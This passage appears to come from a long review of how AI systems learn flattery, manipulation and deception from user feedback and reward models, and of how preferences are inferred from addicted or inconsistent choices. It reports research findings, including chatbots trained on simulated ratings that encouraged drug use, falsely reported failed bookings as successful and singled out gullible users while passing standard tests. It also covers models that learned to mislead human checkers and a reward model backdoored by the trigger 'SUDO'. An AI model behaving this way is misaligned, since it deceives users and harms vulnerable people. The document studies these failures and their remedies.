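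The table also suggests that a company relying on users to object would keep its most effective tactic, because that tactic didn't drive them away. People disliked the needy and forceful replies enough to consider quitting. The promise of one more thing kept them longest and made them no more likely to quit than a neutral farewell did, although they rated it as more manipulative.

### Whether the law counts dependence as a harm

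De Freitas and colleagues argue that these farewells fit legal definitions of manipulative design, including the one in the European Union's AI Act. The 2024 Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

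The Act doesn't name dependence as a harm, so a regulator would have to show that it was a significant harm in the case at hand. Eighty seconds of unwanted chat would be unlikely to qualify. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time, so a regulator could bring a case about someone whose companion chatbot talked them out of leaving every night for a year. The farewell experiments can't support such a case, because each participant said goodbye only once. The companies that run the apps could track the same users over months, and a regulator would probably need their records.

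## Training experiments: models optimised for feedback that can be gamed

It is unclear whether companion apps learned to beg users to stay through training, but researchers can train a model themselves and choose the feedback it receives. So far they have mostly used small models, and often simulated users, to study what happens when the feedback has a flaw and training reinforces whatever scores well.

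### How search turns a small bias into a habit

Suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, and its flattering and plain answers are both spread evenly in quality from 0 to 10. A judge scores quality perfectly but adds one point to any flattering answer. Given one flattering answer and one plain one, this judge picks the flattering one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

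The model can also write several answers and send the one the judge scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Only a flattering answer can score above 10, and one answer in 100 does, because a tenth of answers flatter and a tenth of those have a quality above 9. The winning answer flatters 23% of the time when the model writes 16 answers, 53% when it writes 64, and 93% when it writes 256. The share rises because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer that also flatters, even though the judge's bias stays the same.

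The user loses little quality in this example, because a one-point bonus can't outweigh a quality gap of more than one point. The loss is greater if the flattery itself does harm, or if the judge can't see quality well, because the bonus then decides more cases. The randomly reversed labels in Wu's experiment mostly weakened the reward signal, whereas a bias that judges share steers the search towards responses that the bias favours.

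Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for both best-of-N and RLHF. For best-of-N, let q be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Selection then changes the rate of a behaviour by N times the covariance between the behaviour and q^(N − 1). When N is large, q^(N − 1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so only those answers matter. Selection can therefore make agreement with a false belief more common even if agreeing answers score worse on average, provided a few of them score extremely well. If the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before selection, there are few agreeing answers to select.

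They tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so it made the model more truthful on most questions. Over the full set, the model was still more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

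### How much flattery annotators reward

Much of the discussion of what causes sycophancy goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). They fitted a statistical model to predict which of two answers annotators had chosen in the HH-RLHF preference dataset, using features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. Other things being equal, annotators favoured truthful answers and also answers that matched the user's beliefs, and matching those beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. *PARROT* (2025), a later paper on testing models for sycophancy, puts the effect at about 6%, based on roughly 15,000 comparisons.

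An answer that agrees with the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had an AI grader record both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF and in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers to their own prompts, the two answers being compared often agreed with the user equally. When they didn't, people preferred the one that agreed more 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, the figure was 52%.

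Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this effect weak and note that it is often largest where agreement is appropriate. This makes it less likely that annotators generally like being flattered, but there are exceptions. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points, compared with 14 points for correct factual claims. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer to invalid moral claims lost slightly more often than it won. The bias therefore seems to depend on who is judging and what they have been asked to do.

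The 59% preference is also about as strong as the imaginary judge's, and enough search turned that judge's bias into a habit. The comparison is rough because some of the 59% reflects agreement that the user deserved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these labels, so their audit can't show how much sycophancy training on them would produce.

The researchers did train models with AI judges, which can introduce the bias without any human annotators. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony, and another AI model wrote the scoring instructions. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models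 trained to show their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 percentage points after ten steps and 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing. When the researchers chose values at random, some made models more sycophantic and others less.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Annotators can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked 45 people to check the models' work. Checkers had three minutes per question, with access to the passage, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

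Training made people approve answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers became hardly any more accurate. The table gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 30% | 48% |

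The checkers didn't put in less effort after the models were trained. But the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself, while the programming model wrote tangled programs that still passed the simple tests people tended to try. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs.

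The programming result is less surprising than it sounds, because the models were rewarded for passing only the two easiest tests for each problem. The researchers chose those tests to imitate how their checkers worked, but a developer could add harder ones. The reading result is stronger evidence about RLHF, because those reward models learned from human judgements. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters, small even at the time, and checkers who were rushed, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

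### Training on simulated thumbs-up

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is the most direct test of training on users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and started the next round with the new version.

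They created four settings where they expected trouble:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as using drugs again, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly.
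- In political conversations, users rewarded agreement with their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot said failed bookings had succeeded. The advice chatbot left out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. The political chatbot, which had been fairly sycophantic from the start, came to endorse even the most extreme views. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

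In a further test, only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful support, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to use clues in each user's description to give harmful support to the 2% and sound advice to everyone else. The descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target users when the clues were less obvious. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with users it had learned to exploit. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

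Models respond to who the user seems to be even without this training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 existing models by adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points, while a profile of somebody else made little difference.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's results on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests could wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

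They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no single way of using this AI judge worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot could still learn to behave badly from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, so it began talking users out of travelling instead, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. This tactic was subtler and still earned good ratings.

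### Whether simulated users are good enough

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, so their experiment shows how such feedback affects a model in training, but not how often real people give it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic. In the other three settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the model being trained and the simulated user, so training could have exploited quirks that the two copies shared but people don't have.

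They reply that a small minority of such people is enough. This is a good answer if vulnerable people can be recognised from what they write and reliably reward harmful replies, but the simulated users were designed to meet both conditions. A real person trying to stay off heroin might thank a chatbot one night for encouraging them to use it, then condemn the chatbot the next morning. Most users also never rate a conversation, which would leave a model with much less feedback to learn from.

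Ratings from real users give the concern some support. Claude users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups to conversations with more potential to weaken their judgement, and OpenAI partly blamed user ratings for the update that made GPT-4o flattering. Neither case shows that a model learned to pick out vulnerable people. It would be indefensible to train a chatbot by trial and error on real people to see whether encouraging them to use drugs improves its ratings, so we are unlikely to get direct evidence on the worst cases.

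The simulated conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short for a system to change what someone wants. When the researchers used conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the chatbot didn't become much more harmful. Better training methods might give a different result.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier study by Micah Carroll and colleagues, did examine gradual changes in preferences. The researchers trained recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online, to maximise simulated users' engagement over time. The systems could increase engagement by shifting users toward preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers then penalised a system for causing preference changes that differed from those they considered safe, such as the changes that would have happened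 without its influence. In simulation, a system trained with this penalty avoided the manipulative shifts and still produced engagement.

To apply the penalty to real people, a developer would need to estimate how their preferences would have developed without the system, usually from records of people whom another recommender had already influenced. Williams and colleagues, who include Carroll, doubt that any such proposal is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

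### Reward models that reverse their verdicts

A reward model could have weaknesses of its own even if the human judgements it was trained to predict were sound. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for such weaknesses in four reward models. It took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly, found the words that most affected each score, and had GPT-4o rephrase them while keeping the meaning. It repeated this until the ranking reversed, up to a limit of 15 times.

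On pairs from HH-RLHF, rephrasing reversed 31% to 53% of the correct rankings. A cruder method reversed 27% to 76% by adding a sentence to the worse answer calling it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better answer that it might be harmful or misleading. A fourth model, which other researchers had deliberately corrupted during training, reversed 92% of its correct rankings when the prompt contained the word "SUDO".

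These rates come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often ordinary rewording changes a verdict. Some of the changes might also affect a person's verdict. One rewrite turned a serious reply to someone who drinks to feel better into a breezy one beginning "Wow", and readers could reasonably mark down an answer that ends by warning them not to trust it. But reinforcement learning also searches for text that scores well, and a reward model with many such weaknesses gives it many ways to raise the score without improving the answer.

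The same study tried to repair the models with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. It used these features to train a small correction to the reward model's score. On HH-RLHF, the correction restored the right ranking in 81% to 100% of cases with added sentences, but in only 21% to 65% of rephrased ones. For added sentences unlike those used in training, its success rate on one model fell from 81% to 69%. Patching a known weakness is apparently easier than making the reward model respond to meaning alone.

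### Changing the score or waiting for the outcome

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing such agreement, but they didn't test it in training. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when the reward was used to pick the best of several answers (best-of-N). A developer using the penalty has to reliably detect both when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong, which is difficult. An answer can agree by leaving something out, and penalising all agreement would make the model argue with people who are right.

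*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets the person giving feedback decide the score but changes when they give it. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers on products whose features only the chatbot could see. For example, if a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and none had it, the chatbot could get a good rating by saying that one did, because the shopper rated the advice before learning that this was false.

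Their remedy, hindsight feedback, lets the evaluator see what happened before giving a rating. Waiting for real outcomes is slow and can expose people to harm, so the researchers had another AI model simulate the shopper's decision and its result. The chatbot's claims don't change what the simulated television can do, so a false promise leads to a disappointed shopper and a poor rating.

An AI model also supplied all the training feedback. When feedback was immediate, the chatbot's satisfaction scores rose while shoppers did worse and worse, until on average they would have been better off buying nothing. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and shoppers' results improved. The same pattern appeared when the chatbot recommended restaurants and online courses.

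Liang and colleagues then tested the trained shopping chatbots on 200 people. Right after deciding whether to buy, people rated the two chatbots almost equally, with 3.74 out of 5 for the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. This experiment gives better evidence than the simulations did that immediate approval can hide bad advice, and it agrees with what Wen and colleagues found on different tasks.

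This was an easy test for hindsight, however. Participants shopped to meet an assigned requirement and read replies written in advance, and a single fact settled whether the advice was good. Judging the letter that the tenant requested would require simulating her landlord's reaction. If simulated landlords gave in to threats more often than real ones do, training would favour threatening letters. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences develop over many steps. Training on shopping also made the model less likely to state falsehoods on other tests, but its sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell only from 0.685 to 0.667.

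Hindsight corrects ratings that depend on a false prediction, as the shopper's did. It helps less when the system has changed the standard someone uses to judge the outcome, as Alice's assistant did by soothing her.

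## Theory: inferring what people value from inconsistent or addicted choices

A woman buys a pack of cigarettes every morning and says she wants to quit. Asking for her feedback in hindsight wouldn't settle what she wants, because she has known for years how smoking makes her feel and what it may do to her lungs. If she asks an AI assistant to take over her shopping, it has to decide whether to buy cigarettes. Economists and philosophers have developed several models of people like her, and models that fit the same purchases can imply different preferences.

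### Four accounts of the same smoker

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that people like her are doing what is best for them, given where they are now. In their model, past smoking lowers a person's wellbeing but raises the benefit of smoking the next cigarette over going without. Suppose the woman's wellbeing would be 0 if she had never smoked, but today it will be −5 if she smokes and −20 if she doesn't. Smoking makes her 15 better off today, so if the harm to her health reduces her later wellbeing by 14, she is right to smoke even though she gives the future full weight. When she says she wants to quit, she may mean that she wishes she had never started, or that she would stop if stopping were less unpleasant. On this view, an assistant that left out her cigarettes would make her worse off.

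Regret is consistent with this theory. In a 2004 study led by Geoffrey Fong, about nine in ten smokers in four countries said they wouldn't have started if they could live their lives again. A rational smoker who is at −5 instead of zero could say the same. She may have started without knowing how easily she would become addicted, a possibility that Athanasios Orphanides and David Zervos added to the theory in 1995.

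The theory also predicts that people will smoke less as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. In 1994, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found signs of this in American cigarette sales. But in 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi showed that smokers who think ahead but lack self-control would respond to prices in much the same way. So the sales figures are evidence that smokers think ahead, but not that smoking is good for them.

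The smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's model have present bias, meaning that they give everything in the future less weight than the present. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker 10 points of pleasure now and 14 points of harm in the next period, and she weights the future at 0.6. When she decides whether to smoke now, the harm counts as only 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which is less than the pleasure, so she smokes. When she decides tonight about tomorrow's cigarette, the pleasure and the harm are both in the future. The total is 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4, so she plans to abstain. In the morning the pleasure is immediate and counts as the full 10 again, so she smokes after all.

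She sincerely means to follow her plan every evening, but anyone who faced these numbers and weighted the future at less than 10/14, or about 0.71, would also break it. If she foresees this, she may pay to restrict her later choices, much as phone users set limits on their apps. If she doesn't, she will keep expecting to quit tomorrow. Economists who use this model usually treat the plan as what she wants, and on that reading the assistant should leave the cigarettes off the list.

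*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) proposes a third model, which draws on dopamine research. Most of the time the smoker is in a cold state and weighs her options sensibly. A cue such as the smell of smoke can put her into a hot state, in which she smokes whatever the consequences. The more she has smoked in the past, the more easily this happens. Her choices in the hot state are mistakes and reveal nothing about her preferences, so an observer should infer her preferences from her choices in the cold state, including the steps she takes to avoid cues.

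This model has different practical implications from present bias. If a smoker in the hot state buys at any price, a tax on cigarettes may only make her poorer, and helping her avoid the cues would be better. The model is probably too extreme, since many cocaine users in the voucher trials resisted the drug for a modest reward. An observer also needs independent evidence of a hot state, such as a nearby cue. Otherwise he could attribute every purchase he disapproves of to one.

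Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which is about free will rather than welfare, distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to lead them to take it. A willing addict is glad to have the desire and would try to restore it if it began to fade. The two may take the drug equally often. A woman who says she wants to quit sounds unwilling, though she might say it only because her doctor is listening.

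Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If the smoker's wish to be rid of her craving deserves more respect than the craving, something other than its place in the hierarchy has to explain why. The wish might deserve more respect because she has thought about it, or because it fits her view of a good life. Watson preferred to ask what a person values, since she may value something without feeling a desire for it.

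### Explanations that behaviour can't rule out

An observer might hope to choose between these accounts by watching the woman for longer, to see whether she crosses the road to avoid the kiosk or would pay someone to lock her cigarettes away. Inverse reinforcement learning, the AI term for working out preferences from actions, relies on a model of how a person's values lead to her actions. Most systems assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips.

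Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a system could learn without assuming how rational people are. They let it know exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, so that more observation can't help. The system then has to split this behaviour into a set of values and a way of choosing, which includes all of the person's errors. They prove that for any values at all, some way of choosing leads from those values to the behaviour. Three such pairs fit the smoker perfectly:

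| What she values | How she chooses | Should the assistant buy cigarettes? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: buying and not buying both score 0 | Follows a fixed routine, whatever she values | It makes no difference |
| What she does: buying scores 1, not buying 0 | Always takes the highest score | Yes |
| The opposite: buying scores −1, not buying 0 | Always takes the lowest score | No |

The last pair leads to the same advice her doctor would give, but for an absurd reason. It also implies that she hates visiting her mother, since she visits every Sunday.

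Her statement that she wants to quit doesn't rule out any of these pairs, because speaking is also an action that each pair can explain. She may say it as part of her routine, because she values saying it, or because she hates saying it and always does what she hates. The same three explanations fit her crossing the road to avoid the kiosk.

Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair that fits the woman's behaviour can be used to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour. The pairs in the table are almost as short as that description, because each one copies her behaviour and adds only a line or two, such as "always take the highest score". A realistic account is longer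 because it has to specify how strong her present bias is, which cues affect her, and which of her choices are mistakes. Preferring simplicity therefore favours the absurd explanations over the realistic one. It also doesn't separate a realistic set of values from its exact opposite, because reversing both the values and the way of choosing takes only a few extra symbols.

Parts of this argument are less secure than the rest. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann can only say that a reasonable language wouldn't be like this. They also give only an informal argument, not a proof, that the realistic account is more complicated.

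To choose between these explanations, the assistant could add an assumption that no record of her purchases could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because it concerns what people value or what counts as choosing well. The assistant might assume, for example, that what people say about their lives when they are calm is better evidence of their values than what they buy during a craving. This would favour present bias or cue-triggered mistakes. Assuming instead that adults generally buy what is good for them would favour rational addiction.

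Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help researchers infer what she values, because different motives can lead to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who may be trying to win money or trying to flatter her opponent by losing. If she wants to win, she might call his bet because her cards are strong. If she wants to lose, she might call because he looks confident. Evidence about wanting and liking in the brain can also help, by showing that someone seeks a drug without enjoying it more. But concluding that enjoyment matters more than seeking still requires an assumption.

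This result rules out only a system that starts with no view of how people choose and learns their values just by watching them. People often agree when they judge one another's values, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Developers share them too, and none would build an assistant on the theory that a woman hates everything she does. Choosing between rational addiction and present bias is harder, because sensible people believe each of them.

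### Building known biases into the inference

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) explicitly models how much a person values each option, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future, how random her choices are, and whether she foresees her own temptations. For each combination of these, a program calculates how likely she would be to act as she did. It then uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable combinations.

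Their main example is someone walking to lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. One walker heads for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she had wanted donuts all along, she would probably have gone to the branch closer to where she started, so her route suggests that she wanted the café and didn't foresee the temptation. Another walker takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop, as someone who knew her own weakness would. In a third example, a person chose donuts on two of three days and took the long way to the café on the other. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the day at the café as a random slip.

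When Evans and colleagues showed the three days to 50 people, 27 of them (54%) thought she preferred the café, which is too close to half to show much of a shared intuition. In an earlier experiment, 120 people saw signs that the walker preferred the café, then rated explanations for one of the two walks. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Without those signs, people more often suggested that the walker liked one branch better or didn't know which places were open. Temptation seems a natural explanation when there is already some evidence of what the person wants, but it is hard to infer from a single walk.

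The smoker's purchases offer similar clues. If she buys one pack at a time although a carton is cheaper per cigarette, she may be rationing herself, or she may be short of money until Friday. A program like this could compare both explanations and look for purchases that distinguish them. This works only because its designers left out the possibility that she hates everything she does, and because they decided that her values are whatever remains after they remove the discounting.

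Biases can even make people's values easier to infer, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality*. Suppose a cigarette will do the smoker 14 points of harm later, and an observer wants to know whether it gives her 9 points of pleasure or 5. If she gave the future its full weight, she would abstain either way, and the observer could not tell which. If she weights it at 0.6, the harm counts as only 8.4, so she smokes if the pleasure is 9 and abstains if it is 5. An observer who knows about her bias can then infer the pleasure from her choice.

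Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people in small artificial worlds. Seven of the eight biases they tried, at some strength, made the person's preferences easier to infer than perfect rationality did. They also simulated drivers merging into a line of traffic, each with one of four possible sets of preferences. The driver who planned furthest ahead merged the same way whatever he preferred, so watching him left the system about as uncertain as before. The most short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, so watching him reduced the uncertainty from four equally likely possibilities to the equivalent of about two.

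In these comparisons, each simulated person had only one bias, and the system knew exactly which one and how strong it was. A real smoker may be present-biased, tired and wrong about the risks at once. Chan and colleagues couldn't run the same test on real people, because nobody has an independent record of their true preferences to check the system's answers against.

Even an assistant that knows a person's bias exactly may be unable to work out what she values. Suppose it knows that the smoker weights the future at 0.6 and that a cigarette gives her 10 points of pleasure. When she smokes, it can conclude only that the later harm is below 16.7 points. If the harm is 8, smoking is worth it by the standard she uses when she plans ahead, but if it is 14, it isn't. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*,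 prove that the behaviour of anyone who doesn't discount exponentially generally contains too little information to identify the best course of action, however much of it a system observes. Exponential discounters reduce the value of a reward by the same proportion for each further step of delay, and they are the only people who never change their plans merely because time has passed.

They illustrate the underlying problem with a gym membership. A person loses 1 point by joining and 16 by exercising at the next step, then gains 30 from the exercise a step later. She divides the value of anything one step away by two and anything two steps away by three. Joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so she joins. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. To say which policy is best for her, someone first has to decide whether her judgment was better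 when she joined or when she went home.

Offering the smoker choices in advance would help. If she decides today to turn down a cigarette tomorrow, the cost must be above 10. Choices made at different distances in time are therefore much more informative than a long record of kiosk purchases, though concluding that the advance choice is the one to respect requires a further assumption.

### When the model of the person is wrong

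Suppose the woman smokes whenever a cigarette would give her more than 8.4 points of pleasure. An assistant that correctly assumes she weights the future at 0.6 infers a later cost of 14. If it wrongly assumes a weight of 0.7, it infers a cost of 12 and still concludes that a cigarette giving her 10 points of pleasure isn't worth smoking. If it assumes she has no present bias, it infers a cost of 8.4 and orders the cigarettes. In this example, the small error in the weight doesn't change the advice, but ignoring the bias reverses it.

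Chan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. Treating a biased person as rational apart from random slips could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the initial guess about what they value. Modelling the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, was often much better than assuming random slips.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred values. The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the system happens to observe, which a real person is unlikely to do. The paper also proves that if behaviour responds smoothly enough to values, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the model and the person,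 so a better model lowers this limit.

The condition roughly means that making an option more rewarding never makes someone switch away from it. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but they also give a navigation problem where it fails. People who manage their own temptations could violate it too. If donuts become more tempting, the walker who knows her weakness may start taking the long way round and eat fewer of them. A smoker who is trying to quit may do the same with cigarettes, so the reassuring result is least certain for the people this section is about.

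In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They prove that if a system's assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the inferred values will resemble the true ones. For example, entering a tobacco shop might gain the woman 900 points, and leaving it one step later might lose her 1,000. If she multiplies the value of the next step by 0.90, the two cancel out and don't affect what she does. A system that assumes 0.90 therefore can't determine from her behaviour whether she has these values, and may attribute them to her. If the true figure is 0.91, they no longer cancel, and the system has given her a reason worth 10 points to stay out of the shop. That is more than the four points at stake in her original decision, and doubling the invented values would double the mistake.

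Nobody values entering a shop at 900 points and leaving it at −1,000, and a developer could build a system that excludes such values. Skalse and Abate agree that narrowing the possibilities might help, but point out that the developer would have to be sure this didn't exclude the person's true values. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single set of values fits the data best, when usually many fit equally well. The two papers are compatible, because Skalse and Abate examine whether anything rules out a large error, while Hong and colleagues examine how large errors are under favourable conditions. A developer can reasonably hope that a roughly correct model will give roughly correct values, but can't treat this as proven for any particular user.

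### A platform that mistakes impulse for value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies these ideas to a social media company that wants only to make its users happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest was hoping someone would take the chips away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

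In their model, each user has an impulsive side (system 1) and a far-sighted side (system 2). If a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 gets value from the posts until it has had enough, and after that more posts only use up time.

Suppose each post is worth 2 points to system 2, and the time it takes would be worth 1 point elsewhere. After each post there is a 10% chance that the user has had enough, so she wants ten posts on average. If p is the chance that she goes on to another post on impulse, she reads an average of p/(1 − p) posts more than she wants. The table shows how this affects her.

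| Chance that impulse carries her on | Posts she wants | Posts she reads | Net gain per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 92% | 10 | 21.5 | −1.5 |
| 0%, with posts that interest her for longer | 19 | 19 | 19 |

A company that measured only the length of visits would think it was steadily improving as the chance rose from 0% to 90%. At 92%, a visit would leave the user worse off on average. In the model, her System 2 foresees this, so she stops visiting altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. Visits of 19 posts can also mean a net gain of either 1 or 19, and their length doesn't show which.

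Real users may not quit so promptly. The participants in the 2020 phone experiment slightly underestimated how much they would use their apps, and someone who makes that mistake could keep visiting an app that leaves them worse off. The model also treats system 2 as the real person, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It would count an evening of happily watching videos as a loss if the user's far-sighted side had wanted to stop after the third. Kleinberg and colleagues want companies to use at least some evidence beyond engagement to find out which of their content is like chips and which is like salad, but they don't conclude that everything impulsive is bad.

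### Asking people what they want to want

Brown's *Recommended Selves* makes a philosophical version of this complaint, arguing that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires by design because they learn mostly from engagement. Brown cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that people's actions aren't enough to reveal their preferences. In Brown's example, someone watching a smoker light up can't tell whether she is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. Similarly, a person who watches a video for twelve seconds may like it, may find it eye-catching but a waste of time, or may have looked away from the screen because their spouse was talking. A recommender that counts seconds will show them more videos like it in all three cases.

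Brown wants companies to ask people directly, for example through surveys, a choice between feeds that rank posts differently, or a recommender that people can talk to. He is right about viewing time, but other behaviour can reveal second-order desires, such as setting a limit on an app or taking the long way round to avoid the donut shop. Such actions could be especially useful evidence because, as Brown acknowledges, many people ignore the controls that platforms already offer.

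Asking people about their second-order desires is worthwhile only if their answers are reasonably steady, and there is less evidence about this than about the stability of ordinary preferences. General values, such as the importance of tradition, are fairly stable over several years, which suggests that a wish to live a certain kind of life may be too. But in 2005 John Hughes and colleagues reported that smokers' intentions to quit can change within weeks. An intention isn't quite the same as a second-order desire, since a smoker may always wish she didn't crave cigarettes but plan to quit only in weeks when it seems possible.

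Armstrong and Mindermann collect evidence that people's judgements about their own values and rationality are also unstable. The order of questions can change what people say about their values. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. These changes may have been improvements, but they still mean that a system can't treat one answer about what a person wants to want as a fixed standard for correcting everything else.

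Brown accepts that people partly construct their second-order desires. In his example, a lawyer who would rather be a painter might first form that wish when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law. He thinks recommendations can prompt the same kind of reflection. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. If she had controlled her feeds completely, she might never have seen those suggestions.

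People can also draw the wrong conclusion about themselves from what a recommender shows them. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills up with posts for conservative women. She decides that she must be behaving like a conservative and starts avoiding her relatives, but she is getting the posts because of the part of London she lives in. Brown proposes that recommenders show the reason for each suggestion, so that Farah would know this. Developers don't yet know how to do this well for the most complex systems.

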